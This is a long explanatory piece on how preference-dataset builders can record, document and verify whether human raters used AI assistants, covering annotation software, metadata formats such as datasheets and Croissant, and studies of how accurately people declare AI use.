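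Builders can also lose the link when they export the data. Label Studio's full JSON export keeps annotations and predictions together. The smaller JSON_MIN format drops every field specific to Label Studio, leaving the same bare rows in which Ruth, Tomas and Ines looked identical.

### Putting the assistant inside the software

Pre-filled suggestions cover only the help that the builder chose to give. A chat assistant inside the labelling software can also record the help that raters seek. *Potato 2.0* (Jurgens, Chen and Iyer, 2026) presents a major update of Potato with several forms of AI assistance, including a sidebar where the rater can question a language model about the current item. If Tomas asked about lisinopril there, the software would save his question, the reply and the time of each message under that item. An analyst could read the mode of use from the conversation without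 depending on Tomas to describe it.

Potato's *Chat Support (LLM Annotator Assistance)* shows the model's name in the project's configuration file but not in the saved messages. A builder who changes the model partway through has to keep every configuration with its dates, or nobody will know which model answered. The name in the file also may not identify the exact version. One example in the documentation, "gpt-4o-mini", lacks the release date that another, "claude-sonnet-4-20250514", includes.

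A saved conversation may also differ from what the model wrote. Label Studio's *Chat*, available only in paid editions, lets annotators talk to a model and rate its replies, and a project can also let them edit those replies. *Chat* is mainly for collecting and judging conversations, but anyone who adapted it as an assistant for annotators would need to turn editing off.

The sidebar's log doesn't cover tools outside the software. The sample instructions in Potato's documentation tell the model to give guidance without revealing the answer. That suits Tomas, who wants a fact, but Ines wants a verdict and can get one from her own chatbot. If she does, her log will be empty, like Ruth's. An empty log shows only that the rater didn't use the built-in assistant, so the form still has to ask about other help. The question can be narrower, though: "Did you use anything outside this window?"

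A built-in assistant may also change the labels themselves. Raters who would have worked alone may try it because it is there, which would spread one model's errors to more labels. A builder could randomly assign raters different models and log which one each rater had. An analyst could then measure how much the choice of assistant affects the labels.

### What the records reveal about raters

A log of raters' AI use also records how they work. Potato's default tracking includes clicks, scrolling, the time spent on each part of the screen and how annotators move between items. Its documentation offers sample code that flags annotators as suspicious if, for instance, they spend less than two seconds on more than half of their items. Analysts can use such a log to understand a label, but employers can also use it to decide which annotators to drop.

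Chat transcripts can also expose people outside the project. If Ruth mentions in the sidebar that her mother takes lisinopril, the project's files will contain part of her mother's medical history. Appen asked the workers in its study to record their screens. Screen recording can show a chatbot in another window, but it also captures any private messages on the screen and misses a chatbot used on a phone.

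Annotation tools differ in how they handle consent. *Behaviour Tracking / Statistics*, from the documentation for the research annotation tool CARE, describes tracking that starts only if the user agrees at registration. Potato's general tracking is on by default, though its more detailed keystroke logging is off, so someone building an annotation task can collect a good deal of behavioural data without having considered consent. Asking for consent complicates the analysis, because raters who refuse may use AI differently from those who agree. Their labels need a separate code, or a missing log will look like unaided work. Agreement may also mean little if raters think they will lose the job if they refuse.

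Publishing a dataset can also expose its raters. Argilla's *Importing and exporting datasets and records* explains how to upload a dataset to the Hugging Face Hub, a site for sharing datasets and models. The upload includes the records unless the builder excludes them. In the test export, one column holds a code for the user who answered, and others hold times to the second. CARE's documentation describes its data as anonymous, but removing names is not enough if one code connects all of a person's rows. A colleague who knows that Tomas judged a question about ibuprofen at 10:42 on 14 September could find that row and use his code to find every label he gave and every recorded use of a chatbot. The number of raters an outsider could identify this way depends on what else the dataset contains and what the outsider already knows.

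Builders can reduce the risk without discarding the record. They can publish the date and the label's position in the session instead of the exact time, and replace account codes with new random ones for each release, which still lets analysts compare one rater's labels with another's. The assistant, version and mode can go into the public file, while transcripts and click logs stay with the builder or go only to researchers who agree to protect them. Unusual entries are still a risk, because the only rater who uses a Hungarian translation tool is easy to recognise under any code.

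### Which source to trust for each field

The best source depends on the field, so a builder who combines sources should mark where each entry came from.

| Source | Assistant | Model version | Mode of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The main source for tools outside the software, if the rater remembers and is candid | Weak; usually a product name or whatever the screen shows | The main source for outside tools; least reliable on whether the rater weighed a verdict or just copied it |
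| Usage log | Reliable for built-in tools; no information about others | Reliable if the builder stored the exact release; otherwise only a tag | Reliable for what the software showed; cannot show how the rater weighed it |
| Inference from a written response | Weak | Very weak | Can suggest that AI wrote the text, but not who chose the label |
| Inference from one click | Almost none | None | Almost none for a single label; long runs of matches may suggest copying |

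## What datasheets, data cards and metadata formats record

Tomas's tool-use record may stay in the project's own database, in which case people who download the dataset would still see only an A beside item 412. Most builders publish some documentation with their data, but a document that describes a whole dataset may have no place for a fact about one label.

### Datasheets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) adapts a practice from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. The dataset's builder answers a list of questions in prose, starting with why the dataset exists and ending with who maintains it. The list has no question about which tools the raters consulted.

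Three datasheet questions come close to asking about AI assistants, but a dataset's builder could answer them all honestly without mentioning any. One asks, "Is the software used to preprocess/clean/label the instances available?" The builder would name the labelling software, not the chatbot Tomas uses in another window. Another asks which mechanisms or procedures collected the data, and its examples include "manual human curation" and "software program". Ines's label is a little of both. The third asks who took part in the collection and how much they earned.

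The question about validation is more useful. It covers whether people reported the data themselves and, if so, whether anyone verified it. Raters' declarations of AI use are self-reported, so a dataset builder who publishes them should explain how far to trust them.

The question about dates helps a little even if nobody recorded raters' use of AI, because the collection dates limit which models could have influenced a label. A rater who judged an answer in March 2022 can't have asked ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, while a rater in September 2026 could choose from dozens of assistants.

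A datasheet can't trace an individual label, but Gebru and colleagues state that they did not design datasheets for data provenance or version tracking. They also expect dataset builders to adapt the questions to their field. They give the example of language data, where the labellers' native language may matter. A question about raters' use of AI tools would be the same kind of addition.

The researchers' experience with product teams suggests how to word a question about raters' AI use. Teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in one section, so the researchers moved them to the relevant stages of the work. On legal advice, they also replaced compliance questions with factual ones. Few dataset builders could say whether raters complied with an AI policy, but they can check their files to answer "Which question about AI was on the form, and how many raters answered it?"

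### Data cards and CrowdWorkSheets

A data card is a shorter, structured summary for readers who may not be specialists. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022), in *Data Cards*, developed the format at Google by writing 22 cards with 12 teams and merging the recurring questions into a template with 31 themes. They want a card to cover what shaped the data but can't be inferred from it, including the annotation methods. Raters' use of assistants fits that description, since a reader couldn't tell from three identical rows what Ruth, Tomas and Ines did.

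Readers in their studies also wanted to know about missing information, including whether a builder had withheld it or never had it. For tool use, a card can show this by reporting "declined to say" and "not asked" separately. Writing a card can also reveal gaps in time to fix them, as some teams found when they had to consider why so many values in their data were unknown.

Pushkarna and colleagues recommend preparing the card while the dataset is still being built and assigning each part to the person best placed to fill it in. This is close to essential for model versions, because if the project manager starts writing the card in December, no one may be able to find out which version a rater had used in September.

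*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) is a framework specifically for documenting crowdsourced labels. It covers the decisions in an annotation project: how to formulate the task, whom to recruit, which platform to use, how to analyse the results, and how to release and maintain the data. Descriptions of built-in help and the rules on outside tools fit naturally in the platform stage, and rates of declared use fit in the analysis stage.

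The framework starts with who annotates the data and why that matters. Díaz and colleagues object to treating crowd workers as interchangeable, because people's identities and experiences shape how they judge. AI assistants make this influence harder to document. A description of Ruth helps explain her label, which drew on her mother's experience, but a description of Ines explains much less about the verdict she copied. A builder could recruit raters from ten countries, document them carefully, and still publish labels that all came from one chatbot.

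They also describe an earlier finding that medical experts, when marking which medical relations a text expressed, were more likely than non-experts to mark relations that weren't there, because they already knew the relations to be true. Looking up a fact could have a similar effect on a rater. Once Tomas knows that ibuprofen interferes with lisinopril, he might read a vague sentence about "checking your other medicines" as a proper warning. This is a guess by analogy, but it is a reason to record fact-checking even though it looks like the most harmless mode of use.

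Datasheets, data cards and CrowdWorkSheets describe a dataset or project as a whole, whatever questions a builder adds. A reader could learn from them that raters declared using an AI assistant for 30% of labels, but not whether the label on item 412 was one of them.

### Croissant's fields for responsible AI

Croissant is a machine-readable metadata format for datasets. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, publishes it so that search engines can find datasets and training programs can load them without custom code. A Croissant file describes a dataset's files, columns and data types, while the data itself is usually in separate files.

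MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) adds fields for responsible AI, or RAI. Four of them could hold something about raters' assistants.

| Field | What it is for | What it could hold about assistants |
|---|---|---|
| `rai:machineAnnotationTools` | A list of software used for annotation | Names and versions of assistants |
| `rai:dataAnnotationProtocol` | How people or software produced the labels | The rule on AI use and the question on the form |
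| `rai:dataAnnotationPlatform` | The tool that collected human annotations | The labelling software and any built-in assistant |
| `rai:dataAnnotationAnalysis` | How raw annotations became the published labels | Whether the builder removed or down-weighted assisted labels |

The examples given for `rai:machineAnnotationTools` are programs that annotate text themselves, by extracting concepts or finding names. MLCommons describes labels as coming either from human input or from machine annotation, and a label that a rater produced with an AI tool's help fits neither category. If a builder lists Larkspur in this field without an explanation, a reader could conclude that Larkspur labelled the data without a rater.

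All four fields hold plain text, so the file is equally valid whether a builder writes "GPT-4o", "ChatGPT (various)" or an exact release. Software can find the fields but can't reliably compare their contents across datasets.

The specification distinguishes between metadata about a dataset and metadata about a record, and allows data labelling to be described at either level. A record is the smallest unit of the dataset, such as a sentence, an image or a conversation. Record-level metadata is more detailed than a datasheet but may still be too coarse for preference data. If the record is a comparison and five raters judged it, a note that "an assistant was used" doesn't show which of the five used one. To record that, the builder has to give each label its own row or attach the note to the label.

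### One assisted label in PROV terms

Version 1.1 of MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) recommends describing provenance with PROV-O, a vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). PROV-O has three basic categories, which are entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a label. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity or entity.

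Tomas's label needs seven of them.

| What it is | Kind | How it connects to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The question with answers A and B | Entity | The judging used it |
| Tomas | Agent | Took part in the asking and the judging |
| Larkspur | Agent | Took part in the asking |
| Asking about ibuprofen and lisinopril | Activity | Produced the reply |
| Larkspur's reply | Entity | The judging used it |
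| Judging item 412 | Activity | Produced the label |
| The label, "A" | Entity | Attributed to Tomas |

For Ruth, the record omits Larkspur, the question and the reply. For Ines, the reply contains a verdict, and the builder could add that her label "was derived from" it. But the reply Tomas read also influenced his label, so another builder might use the same link for him. PROV has no ready-made list of modes of use, and two careful builders could describe the same behaviour differently, so it is safer to record the mode in its own field.

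Croissant, the MLCommons metadata format, can record provenance at several levels, from the whole dataset down to a single value. Its example for single values is a set of images labelled by different people. The label column has an annotation, which is a field that describes another field. This annotation links each label to the person who gave it and takes that person's number, age and gender from the same row of the data file.

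A builder who copied that example exactly would attribute one label to Ruth, one to Tomas and one to Ines, and the three would look alike again. The annotation also has to describe the judging. An adapted version could begin like this:

```json
"annotation": {
  "@type": "cr:Field",
  "@id": "comparisons/label/judging",
  "dataType": "prov:Activity",
  "equivalentProperty": "prov:wasGeneratedBy",
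  "subField": [
    {
      "@type": "cr:Field",
      "@id": "comparisons/label/judging/assistant",
      "source": {
        "fileObject": { "@id": "labels.csv" },
        "extract": { "column": "assistant" }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The `equivalentProperty` line records that the judging produced the label. The `subField` points software to the assistant's name in the `assistant` column of `labels.csv`, on the same row as the label. Model version and mode of use would each be another subfield with its own column. This shortened form merges the asking and the judging into one activity, so their order is lost unless the builder adds a column for it.

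Croissant can also store a fixed list of categories, each with a web address that defines it. If dataset builders agreed on definitions for the five modes, they could use the same addresses, and an analyst could then combine "looked up a fact" records from several datasets without guessing whether the label meant the same thing in each. MLCommons still classes this feature as experimental.

According to the Open Data Institute, which co-wrote version 1.1 of Croissant, more than 800,000 datasets on Hugging Face alone carry Croissant metadata, and new adopters include HumanSignal, the company behind Label Studio. This wide adoption makes records of raters' AI tool use easier to publish, but someone still has to collect them. A repository can generate a Croissant file from an existing data card, and if nobody asked raters whether they used a chatbot, neither the card nor the generated file will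 include that information.

### SynPref-40M

Liu and colleagues used SynPref-40M, a dataset of 40 million preference pairs, for their Skywork-Reward-V2 models. The project's description is good and detailed, but readers can't tell from it what happened to an individual label.

The researchers' appendix lists the permitted assistants: GPT-4o, all of OpenAI's o-series models, three Gemini models, two versions each of Claude Sonnet and Grok, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The list covers the whole project and doesn't link individual labels to assistants. The files they describe keeping for the dataset cover its licence, the sources of its pairs and the conditions of use, but not how raters reached their judgments.

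The protocol allows some inferences about mode. Raters had to use a search engine for fact-checking tasks, and for code they had a language model run the program and check that it worked. A reader who knows that a pair is about code can therefore be fairly sure that the rater used a model to help judge its correctness, but can't tell which model.

Language models also influenced the labels before any rater used a chatbot. For each pair, models wrote a description of what a good answer needed and a guideline for choosing between the two. Raters checked and edited these texts, then used them to judge the pair. In a quality check on 500 items, people rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average. Many objective pairs also came with correctness marks that models had made in advance.

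Because raters read this output, every label made under the full protocol is assisted, and a yes-or-no field would contain "yes" in every row. Only the mode of assistance could distinguish a rater who read a guideline and then judged alone from one who asked Gemini for a verdict. Even the five-mode scale fits awkwardly, because setting the criteria for a judgment is different from explaining or criticising an answer. A builder with such a protocol should describe the shared help once, for the project, and use each label's record for help that varied.

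The help matters for more than the raters' own labels. Fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification, while the final training set has 26 million. The language models that labelled further pairs were shown up to eight human-labelled pairs at a time as examples. The human-labelled pairs were also used to train a reward model that helped decide which of the remaining pairs to keep. If some raters copied an assistant's mistaken preference, the later stages could have repeated it in pairs that no person saw. PROV's "was derived from" link can record this chain, but the chain will reveal the raters' use of AI only if the record of their original labels includes it.

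### An agreement table with assisted reference labels

Liu and colleagues relabelled their human-verified pairs in four ways and counted how often the new labels matched the original ones.

| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
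| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

At face value, the table suggests that people and models do better together than either does alone, and that models add six points on objective pairs but almost nothing on subjective ones. With 1,000 subjective pairs in each condition, chance could easily produce a one-point difference.

The reference labels are a problem because raters had AI assistants available when they made them, and may have consulted the same models that labelled pairs automatically. In the early stages, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3 were among those models, and raters were free to consult all four. If a rater accepted a mistake by GPT-4o, GPT-4o could later repeat it and be marked correct.

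If raters had copied 20% of the objective reference labels from the model under test, the model would match all of those and would need to match only 69% of the rest to reach 75% overall. The 20% is hypothetical. The true figure can't be calculated from the published numbers, and it may be far smaller because the protocol prohibited full reliance on models.

The bias may also raise the figure for unaided people, because people also helped make the reference labels, perhaps with the same habits and blind spots as the people who relabelled them. Models working alone came last despite any advantage from the overlap, so the table is decent evidence that these models couldn't replace the raters. It is weaker evidence for the six-point gain from combining people and models, because the combination is judged against labels made with assistants. Some of the improvement in the last row may also come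 from learning how this particular team labelled, since the examples came from the same body of human-verified labels.

With a tool-use record for each reference label, other researchers could calculate the table separately for pairs that raters judged without consulting an assistant, pairs where they looked something up, and pairs where they saw a verdict. If a model's lead shrank on the first group, that would be a reason to suspect copying but not proof of it, since raters probably turned to assistants on the harder pairs, where everyone agrees less. Researchers could then ask specialists to relabel a sample from each group without AI help, but they need the record to know which pairs belong to each group.

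### What a ban, a permission or silence reveals

For any other preference dataset, a reader can start by checking whether its paper or card has a rule about raters using AI assistants and whether the data include a field that records this use.

A ban on AI tools shows what raters were told and that the builder considered the problem. It may have reduced use, but it doesn't show that every label is unassisted. To judge how well a ban worked, a reader needs to know how the builder enforced it and whether raters had a safe way to report a breach. If the builder allowed AI tools, some labels are probably assisted, and the stated permission may narrow down which models raters used, as with SynPref-40M.

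Cards that don't mention raters' AI use are the hardest to interpret, and what the omission means depends on the date. Few raters had a useful chatbot before ChatGPT, so a card from 2021 that doesn't mention one omits very little. If the card for a 2026 dataset doesn't mention AI use, the raters may never have used AI, they may have used it constantly, or the builder may never have asked. An analyst should code all of that dataset's labels as "not asked".

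Of these, only a field in the data provides information about a specific item, such as item 412. Readers still need an explanation of the rule and wording behind that field.

### A model datasheet entry

The entry below is for an invented dataset of 12,000 labels, collected between June and August 2026. It belongs with the datasheet's questions about the collection process, and it refers readers to the data file for individual labels.

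| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | Raters could use any AI tool for any purpose. Pay and future work did not depend on what they declared. |
| Question on the form | "What did AI do for you on this comparison? Include chatbots, translation tools and AI summaries in search results. Choose all that apply." |
| Options | Nothing; looked up a fact; translated or explained something; criticised an answer; suggested which answer was better; chose the answer; not sure; prefer not to say |
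| Timing | After every label from 15 June; earlier labels have the code "not asked" |
| Response | Not asked: 1,500. Declared use: 3,000. Declared none: 6,900. Not sure: 180. Preferred not to say: 420. |
| Model versions | Raters copied a name from the screen for 2,610 of the 3,000 assisted labels. Release dates narrowed 1,900 of these to one version. |
| Check on declarations | In recorded sessions, raters declared 140 of 200 assisted labels, and declared no use for 196 of 200 unassisted ones. |
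| Individual records | Columns `assistant`, `version` and `mode` in `labels.csv` |

The exact wording of the question is included because readers need it to interpret the answers. Gebru and colleagues similarly ask dataset builders for the exact wording of the notices and consent forms they show to people whose data they collect.

The counts by assistant and mode need a second table. Merrow is another invented chatbot.

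| Assistant | Looked up a fact | Translated or explained | Criticised an answer | Gave a verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkspur | 900 | 150 | 210 | 540 | 1,800 |
| Merrow | 420 | 60 | 90 | 180 | 750 |
| AI summary in a search engine | 280 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 280 |
| Other or unknown | 50 | 70 | 20 | 30 | 170 |
| Total | 1,650 | 280 | 320 | 750 | 3,000 |

Each label appears once, under the mode of AI use that took over most of the judgment and the assistant used in that mode. "Gave a verdict" combines the options for suggesting and choosing. Unusual tools are listed as "other" because their names could identify a rater.

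Raters declared using AI tools for 29% of the 10,500 labels for which the form asked the question. If they had used an assistant for every label they marked "not sure" or "prefer not to say", the share would be 34%. Verdicts account for a quarter of declared use, and Larkspur gave 72% of them, so its errors are the ones to look for first.

The check on declarations suggests a larger problem, because raters declared only 70% of their assisted labels (the sensitivity). They declared 98% of their unassisted labels as unassisted (the specificity). An analyst can use both figures to correct the totals, but not to identify which labels were misdeclared. The entry should also explain how the builder ran the check. These raters had agreed to be recorded and knew that someone could compare the recording with their answers, so 70% may be too high for ordinary work.

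## How accurate raters' declarations are

The 70% and 98% in that datasheet entry are invented, but every project that collects declarations has two such figures, even if nobody has measured them. They come from sorting labels by the rater's actual and declared use of AI tools. If every answer in the check was yes or no, the 400 labels fall into four groups.

| | Rater used an assistant | Rater used none |
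|---|---|---|
| Declared use | 140 | 4 |
| Declared none | 60 | 196 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

The first column gives the sensitivity (raters declared AI use for 140 of 200 assisted labels) and the second gives the specificity (they declared no use for 196 of 200 unassisted labels). Each figure uses only one column, so neither depends directly on how common assisted labels are in the dataset.

How far an analyst can trust a single declaration depends on what share of the labels are assisted. Suppose raters declare AI use on 70% of assisted labels and 2% of unassisted ones. If 300 of 1,000 labels are assisted, raters would declare 210 of them plus 14 unassisted labels, so 94% of the declarations would be correct. If only 50 are assisted, raters would declare 35 of them plus 19 unassisted labels, and about 65% of the declarations would be correct.

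Filling in the columns requires evidence of raters' AI use other than their own declarations. A recording or a usage log can provide this for each label. Studies without either have mostly looked for signs that a person working alone would hardly ever produce, or used a classifier to estimate how many people in a group used AI. The first method identifies a few near-certain users and misses the rest. The second gives an estimate that can be compared with the number who admitted use, but the ratio of admitted to estimated users equals the sensitivity only if the estimate is right and nobody falsely claims to have used AI.

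### Crowd workers who wrote summaries

Crowd work resembles preference labelling in pay, pace and platforms, and *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* checked crowd workers' declarations against both kinds of evidence. In its second experiment, on 23 July 2023, 720 workers on Prolific (a platform for paid research participants) each summarised a medical abstract. The rates of AI use are out of date, since ChatGPT was less than a year old at the time, but the gap between use and admission may have changed less.

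The researchers randomly assigned the workers to nine conditions, which combined three versions of the instructions with three formats for the abstract. One version of the instructions did not mention AI, another asked for a summary in the worker's own words, and a third told workers not to use AI and warned that the researchers would monitor them. The abstract appeared as ordinary text, as an image, or as text that workers could not copy.

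Workers then saw a follow-up page with the question, "Did you use AI tools like ChatGPT to accomplish the previous task?" The published article shortens this to a question about ChatGPT, but the full wording also covers other companies' assistants. The page included a promise that workers would still be paid and that no answer would harm their accounts.

In each cell below, the first figure is the share of workers who admitted use and the second is the classifier's estimate.

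| Instructions | Ordinary text | Text as an image | Copying disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 15.8% / 27.6% | 10.4% / 21.5% | 4.9% / 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 13.2% / 28.5% | 6.6% / 19.8% | 3.6% / 19.3% |
| Do not use AI | 3.0% / 24.0% | 6.6% / 15.9% | 9.1% / 15.8% |

With ordinary text and no mention of AI in the instructions, the number of workers who admitted using AI was 57% of the estimated number who used it. When the instructions prohibited AI, it was 13%. Estimated use hardly changed, but the share of workers who admitted it fell from 15.8% to 3.0%. The uncertainty intervals are wide (8.5–24.4% and 0–7.1%) but don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

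In the right-hand column, by contrast, where copying was disabled, more workers admitted using AI under the ban than without it, although the classifier estimated that fewer had used it. Each condition had about 80 workers, so 3.0% is two or three people and 9.1% is about seven. The row averages are steadier. Workers whose instructions did not mention AI admitted 42% of estimated use, and workers under the ban admitted 34%. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that many users deny using AI than that a ban makes denial far more common.

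The classifier's errors also matter. It recognised more than 96% of the unedited AI summaries in its validation data, but a worker who rewrites half of a chatbot's draft produces a kind of text that was not in its training data. In the first experiment, it marked 33.3% of summaries as AI-written, while GPTZero, a commercial detector, marked 28.5%. The estimate of 27.6% has an interval of 21.0–34.6%, so the 57% could be anywhere from 46% to 75%. That range does not include the uncertainty from the small number of workers who admitted use.

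Stronger evidence about individuals comes from 31 workers who left one of two signs of AI use: they finished faster than a quick reader and typist could, or they pasted in text with a trace of ChatGPT's web page. Only 11 of them (35%) admitted using AI. Because the group is so small, the true share for workers like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 53%. They are also unusual among AI users, because those who edited the text and took their time would leave neither sign.

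*Prevalence and Prevention* also reports that 31 of 689 workers admitted use although neither the signs nor the classifier had marked them. The preprint and the published article both include this sentence, but its numbers don't fit its description. The 31 workers with a telling sign and these 689 add up to all 720 workers, so the 689 must include people whom the classifier did mark. The rates in the table also imply about 59 admissions in total, if the conditions were equal in size, but the reported admissions, 11 and 31, add up to only 42. One explanation that fits is that the count of 31 admissions is correct but 689 is the wrong denominator.

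Researchers can't calculate specificity from that sentence in any case, because they would need a group of people known to have used no AI, and this experiment had none. A worker who admits using AI when no detector has flagged it is probably telling the truth about a summary the detectors missed.

### Surveys of online participants

Asking people about their habits can produce a much higher rate of declared AI use than asking about the task they have just finished. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed participants from a popular research platform, and 34% reported using language models to help them answer open-ended survey questions. This is more than twice the highest admission rate in the summary experiment. But these reports were not about a particular piece of work, and the figure doesn't show how many of the participants' answers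 involved AI.

In July 2026, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues gave Prolific participants the statement "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study" (*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 2026). Someone who had done so in only one of two hundred studies would truthfully agree. The researchers note that the statement measures lifetime use, whether or not a study prohibited it.

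They asked 504 people directly whether the statement was true of them. Another 1,996 took part in a list experiment, in which people report how many statements on a list are true of them without saying which. Only some lists include the sensitive statement, so the difference in average counts estimates the share of the whole group for whom it is true. A preference project could use the same method to find out whether its raters conceal AI use, but it couldn't use the answers to correct the record for an individual item, such as item 412.

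*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) asked participants whether they had used AI on the survey they had just completed, and promised that their answer would not affect their pay. Every participant in its three Prolific conditions denied using AI. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, another crowd-work platform, 38.8% admitted it, and a check for copying and pasting had already flagged 89.5% of those who admitted it. The same question can evidently produce very different rates in different crowds, so a dataset builder shouldn't use a sensitivity figure from another platform.

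The researchers suspect that some of the Mechanical Turk admissions were false, because a participant who picks options at random, or uses a script to do so, will sometimes claim AI use that never happened. The researchers recommend discarding such responses anyway, which makes sense for a survey. But in a preference dataset, random clicking would lower the specificity of the declarations and put careless unassisted labels in the assisted group. An analyst who found that assisted labels were noisier might then attribute the noise to the AI tools.

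### Reviewers who agreed not to use AI

Crowd workers have little invested in any one task, so experts may be more reliable. Peer reviewers resemble expert raters because they are specialists who judge other people's work, though they write long reviews rather than give preference labels. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, let reviewers state a preference between two policies. One prohibited language models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish reviews. The organisers did not assign the strict policy to anyone who had strongly preferred the permissive one.

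They nevertheless found that 506 reviewers under the strict policy had used a language model in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. The share among reviews under the strict policy must be higher, because the total includes reviews whose writers were free to use AI.

The organisers' check relied on a recognisable trace that appeared in a review when the reviewer gave the paper to a language model and used its output. A person confirmed each case, and the organisers calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly marked even one review. The method was therefore very unlikely to produce false accusations, but it could miss many cases. Models did not always produce the trace, reviewers could remove it or rewrite the text, and information about the method was public for most of the review period. A reviewer who asked a chatbot about one theorem in her own words would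 probably have left no trace. The count of 506 is therefore a lower bound, and the true number is unknown.

It also counts broken promises, which are not quite the same as false declarations, because the reviewers gave their agreement before they did the work. Some might have admitted using AI if a form had asked them about each review afterwards, and several wrote to the organisers to accept responsibility after they were caught. A preference project that asks raters to accept an AI policy only when they join also collects promises rather than declarations.

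The check found AI use in more than half of a reviewer's reviews for only 51 of the 506 reviewers. Even allowing for missed cases, this suggests that people often use AI for some items and not others, and that a single declaration per person would be wrong about many items.

### Declared and detected use in journals

Journal manuscripts are less like preference labels, because teams write them over months, but the sample is much larger. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) examined 49 BMJ Group journals, which began requiring authors to disclose AI use in April 2024. By November, 1,431 of 25,114 submissions (5.7%) had disclosed AI use. The paper contrasts this with surveys in which 50–76% of researchers reported using AI in their research. The gap overstates under-reporting, since a researcher who uses AI for some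 work may not have used it for the submitted paper.

The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, requires authors and reviewers to answer questions about AI use. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 2,257 of 82,829 manuscripts (2.7%) between September 2023 and May 2025. The monthly rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2%. The study did not measure actual use, so the rise could mean that more authors used AI, that more of those who used it declared it, or both.

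The best comparison for detected use comes from 10 journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran an AI-text detector on submissions from 2021 to 2024. For 2024 submissions, it flagged 23% of abstracts, 10% of methods sections and 4.8% of reviewers' comments. It flagged 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, so false positives can explain very little of the 23% unless human writing has since become more like a chatbot's.

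If BMJ authors used AI as often as the AACR authors did, they declared about 25% of their use. For the JAMA Network, the figure would be about 12%. These are rough guesses, because the journals cover different fields and the detector measured something different from what authors were asked to declare. It could only find AI text in an abstract, while an author might have used AI to write code or search the literature. It also couldn't distinguish text that AI had written from text that AI had translated or edited.

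Reviewers seem to declare even less. The highest declared rate at any JAMA Network journal was 0.9%, compared with a detected rate of 4.8% in AACR reviews. Both publishers restricted reviewers' AI use, which is one likely reason the declared rate was low. After the AACR journals prohibited it in late 2023, detected cases fell from 46 to 34 in a quarter and then began to rise again.

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025, later published in *PNAS*) reports the lowest declared rate. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with writing. For early 2025, when the disclosure rate had reached 0.43%, they calculated that about 40 papers showed signs of AI for each one that disclosed it.

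That ratio is less exact than it sounds. It is an estimated proportion of AI content divided by the proportion of papers with a disclosure. If the typical AI-assisted paper were only half AI text, the content would be spread over twice as many papers, and the ratio would be closer to 80 to 1. An error in the opposite direction is also likely, because He and Bu counted disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements and could have missed those made elsewhere. Many journals ask for a separate statement before the references, and a few collect the information in the submission system or a cover letter.

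| Journals | Period | How authors declared use | Declared rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ Group | April–November 2024 | Required disclosure at submission | 5.7% |
| JAMA Network | September 2023–May 2025 | Required answers at submission | 2.7% |
| Full texts in He and Bu's sample | From 2023 | Statement in the methods or acknowledgements | 0.1% |

The two publishers that asked authors about AI use at submission got far more declarations than the search of published papers found. Some of the difference must come from the choice of journals, the dates and the statements the search missed, and nobody assigned authors to one method or the other. Still, asking everyone probably made some difference. This is a reason to ask raters about AI use after each label instead of relying on them to mention it in a comment box.

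### False denial, inattention and disagreement

The 60 undeclared assisted labels in the first table could have several causes. Ines knows that she copied a verdict and presses "none" anyway. Another rater, working fast, presses the first button without reading the question. Tomas reads the question, remembers looking up lisinopril, and decides that checking one fact doesn't count as using AI. Only Ines has made a false denial, but all three answers lower the sensitivity equally.

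A project has to know which of these problems is most common before it can do much about inaccurate declarations. A promise not to punish raters might change Ines's answer, but it wouldn't affect a rater who hasn't read the question. A form without a default answer would help with inattention, and examples of what counts as AI use would help Tomas.

The detection studies only partly separate these causes. JAMA Network authors had to answer the questions, so they can't have overlooked them, though a busy author may answer without much thought. In He and Bu's sample, many authors may never have seen a question. He and Bu suggest that some authors know the new policies better than others, and that it is unclear how much AI use requires disclosure.

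A reader commenting on Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) uses voice recognition software because of a disability, and pointed out that it is a form of AI, as is a spellchecker. The reader would resent seeing it in the same category as ChatGPT but couldn't see how to avoid that. A rater in this position could answer a broad question about AI use with yes or no in good faith, so some honest answers would be wrong.

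Even people who don't fear exposure may misreport their AI use because they don't realise it broke the rules. In an interview with the University of California, a researcher who had studied student cheating with an indirect survey method called the resulting estimates conservative. The method made it easier for students to be honest, but they still had to recognise when their use of AI broke the rules, which the researcher described as challenging. A form for raters can avoid part of this difficulty by asking what the tool did instead of whether its use was allowed.

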